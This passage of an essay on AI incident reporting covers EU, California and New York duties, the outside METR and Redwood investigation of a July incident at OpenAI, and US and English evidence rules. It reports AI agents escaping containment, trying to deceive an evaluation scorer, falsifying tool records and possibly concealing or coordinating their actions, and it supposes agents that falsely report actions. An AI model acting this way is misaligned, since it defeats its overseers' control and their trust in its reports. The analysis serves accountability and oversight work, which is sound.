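Companies with the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice. Pustozerova and colleagues consider its Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Signatories report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

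The code requires an account of the chain of events and an analysis of the root causes. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. The code does recognise that nobody can reconstruct an incident from information gathered only afterwards.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer's incident report to the state's Office of Emergency Services must give the date of the incident, why it is reportable, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short, plain description. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's.

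| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | In force, but most high-risk rules postponed |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
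| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

A developer can easily write a short, plain description of an incident when there is only one account of it. If the developer's log and the victim's log disagree, the developer can comply by describing only its own version.

### Where these duties leave gaps

It is unclear whether any of these laws would have required a report on the July attack. The EU's reporting duty covers a compromised agent only if one of the listed harms follows, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. OpenAI was also testing its agents, not selling a high-risk system. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and the code may not cover such models.

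California's definition covers certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The last category excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it. The July agents tried to deceive a scorer during an evaluation designed to test something else, so OpenAI and the state could reasonably disagree about whether that category applied.

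The other gap appears when several companies hold the evidence. In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a recruitment agent's transcript contains the sentence "I have invited the applicant to an interview", but the email company's log shows no message. The agent's provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control. The email company isn't a provider or deployer of the AI system, so the Act doesn't require it to keep the log that contradicts the transcript. An authority can demand the provider's logs under Article 21, but it has to know about the conflict before it can look for the email company's log.

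Companies may also report as little as possible to protect trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest learning from EU aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and generally protects people from punishment for honest mistakes they report. Similar rules could encourage an engineer to report that two logs disagree before anyone outside the company finds out.

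### The outside investigation at OpenAI

No regulator ordered the investigation by METR and Redwood. OpenAI agreed to it, and on 29 July the two sides settled on seven questions for Wijk and colleagues to answer:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
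5. Did the agents take steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about the benchmark. The question was fair because many of the tasks were impossible, but it also invited an answer that partly blamed the benchmark's creators. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope.

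METR had proposed a much broader inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
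| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | No; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

OpenAI told the researchers that its own staff couldn't use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the researchers from replaying an episode on that model to test what caused the agents' choices.

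#### Redaction and independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought in their private version, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. The researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The researchers had secured the right to broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, so readers can see many of its limits.

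The researchers accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them the API credits they used to read the transcripts. They also revised the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and were not asked to confirm it.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this concern affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also argue that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a good precedent by letting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way.

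Critics object to letting the company under investigation decide who investigates it. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In September US senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting independent accountability. He asked whether it had restricted the researchers' access to information, and requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. That list would help show whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, a question the researchers had to leave out.

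The objection applies most strongly to what the report omits. OpenAI gave the researchers more data when they complained about gaps, and they published findings that embarrassed the company, such as the falsified tool records. The terms are more likely to have softened the wording than to have produced a false finding. But readers can't check this, because they can't see the private version or the changes OpenAI requested.

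### What a public investigator can demand

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and some other transport accidents, can investigate without being invited. It can enter an accident site, inspect records, and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. After a plane crash, the operator must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes custody of them. The NTSB also chooses which questions to ask and publishes its own conclusions.

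The NTSB still needs help from manufacturers and operators. Under its party system, they provide experts who help establish the facts but take no part in determining the probable cause. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla published information that investigators hadn't yet vetted. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company could end its cooperation, and the investigators had no power to continue without it.

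The NTSB can't impose penalties or order a manufacturer to change its product. US law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps learning from an accident separate from deciding who pays for it. Major investigations often take a year or more, so a similar agency for AI would have to secure transcripts and model versions long before it reached any conclusions.

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony about serious AI incidents and bring in specialists such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. According to Reuters (2026), six House members proposed a narrower measure in July, under which developers of the most powerful models would submit them to independent security audits. Accredited auditors might find weak containment before an incident, but someone would still have to investigate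 afterwards. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of the July attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. Congressional committees can demand records, but few have staff who could analyse a thousand transcripts.

### Machine records in US courts

In federal court, a party offering a record must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For a computer record, the party can meet this requirement under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the record in writing instead of testifying.

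In the invented deletion case, the assistant's vendor could use such a certificate to show that the transcript came from its harness. The sentence "I have deleted budget-old.xlsx" would then be authentic even if the agent had deleted nothing. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably wouldn't exclude it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The storage company's log would be the best way to challenge the sentence.

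Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, also notes that authentication has a much lower threshold than reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the two by mentioning accuracy. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo to the committee warned that repealing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence.

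#### Proposed Rule 707

An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. A party that offers AI output without an expert usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

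The committee published a first version of the rule for comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft in Furman's report covers only "artificial intelligence". It requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system produced the output.

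No court has applied the redraft, so the answers below are only a reading of its text.

| Record | Would Rule 707 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service's log | Probably not | Ordinary software recorded an event |
| An agent's sentence "I have deleted the file" | Probably not | A person could say this without being an expert |
| An agent's explanation of why a server failed | Probably | A person would need technical expertise |
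| An AI analyst's report that 96 transcripts contain altered records | Yes, unless an expert presents it | It is a technical conclusion drawn from data |

The rule would therefore be most useful against unchecked reports from AI analysts. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. An investigator who has planted known cases and read a random sample could show the judge the results. But an agent's false claim about its own action could still reach the jury without a reliability test.

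Rule 707 may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the redraft and asked for more expert advice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years away. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts who addressed the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party that objects to AI output must rely on existing rules.

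#### Claims that a record is fake

The same committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI, though it isn't convinced that courts need the rule. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts. Under the draft, a party that calls an item fake first has to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it was fabricated. The other side then has to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

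The draft covers text as well as video, so it might apply to a transcript in which an agent has altered a tool result. The finding that about 7% of the July transcripts contained altered records probably wouldn't be enough to challenge a particular transcript. The challenger would need evidence specific to that transcript, such as a server log that shows a different command.

### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

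In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed prosecutors to rely on a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

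The Post Office cases show how much harm this can do when one party holds the records. In 1999 the Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Over about 15 years, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because the system showed money missing. Many insisted that the shortfalls weren't real. They needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the records of known errors. The Post Office often failed to obtain that data or disclose it to the defence.

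In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

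The presumption that computers work correctly can't settle a conflict between two computers' records. If a court presumes that both the harness and the storage service worked correctly, the conflict between their records is itself evidence that something went wrong. But a defendant can make this argument only with access to both records. Many branch managers had only Horizon's figures and their own memory. Someone accused because of an agent's log could be in the same position if the log that contradicts it belongs to another company or has expired.

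The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025, but the presumption still applied at the end of that year. The ministry wanted to exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from the reform, so it faced the same problem of definition as the American committee. Making prosecutors prove that every digital record is reliable would be costly. Requiring the holder of a disputed record to disclose its error logs and access history would cost less and would have given the Horizon defendants much of what they needed.

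### A report that keeps contradictions visible

A final report should give each important claim its own entry, with the records that support it, the records that oppose it, how confident the investigator is, and what is missing. In the invented refund case, it might look like this:

| Claim | Supporting records | Opposing records | Confidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer received two refunds | Bank statement; payment service's log | None found | High | Nothing |
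| The agent called the refund tool once | Agent's transcript | None found | Moderate, since only one source covers it | A record of tool calls kept outside the agent's machine |
| The tool resent the request | A 4.8-second gap, close to the tool's 5-second retry setting | None, but a second agent could have sent it with the same credential | Moderate | The service's gateway log, which it deletes after 30 days |
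| The service processed one request twice | None; an AI-generated summary makes the claim but adds no evidence | None found, but the timing would then be a coincidence | Low | The same gateway log |

The last two claims can't both explain the second refund, but the report should include both. If it gave only the more likely one, a reader who later obtained the gateway log might not know why the log mattered. A report that says "none found" should list the records the investigator searched.

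Investigators should give the reasons for their level of confidence in a finding. Wijk and colleagues, for example, explain why they think agents are unlikely to have altered the message board and why they can't rule it out. A regulator or judge who disagrees can then see which fact to question.

Different recipients may need different versions of an incident report. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company needs to log from what it should disclose, and warn that someone could attack a system just to force its operator to reveal secrets in the report. For standardised reports, they favour broad categories over narrative text, which can expose private details. Categories make contradictions harder to express, so a form should at least let the reporter mark a claim as disputed and identify who holds the conflicting record.

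Every version should use the same numbers for the same claims. If a company removes something, the report should note the removal and identify the affected claims. If the first report to a regulator was wrong, the investigator should correct it in a dated update and keep the original. In the refund case, an update might record that the gateway log arrived on day 20, showed two requests with the same identifier, and raised confidence in a retry from moderate to high.
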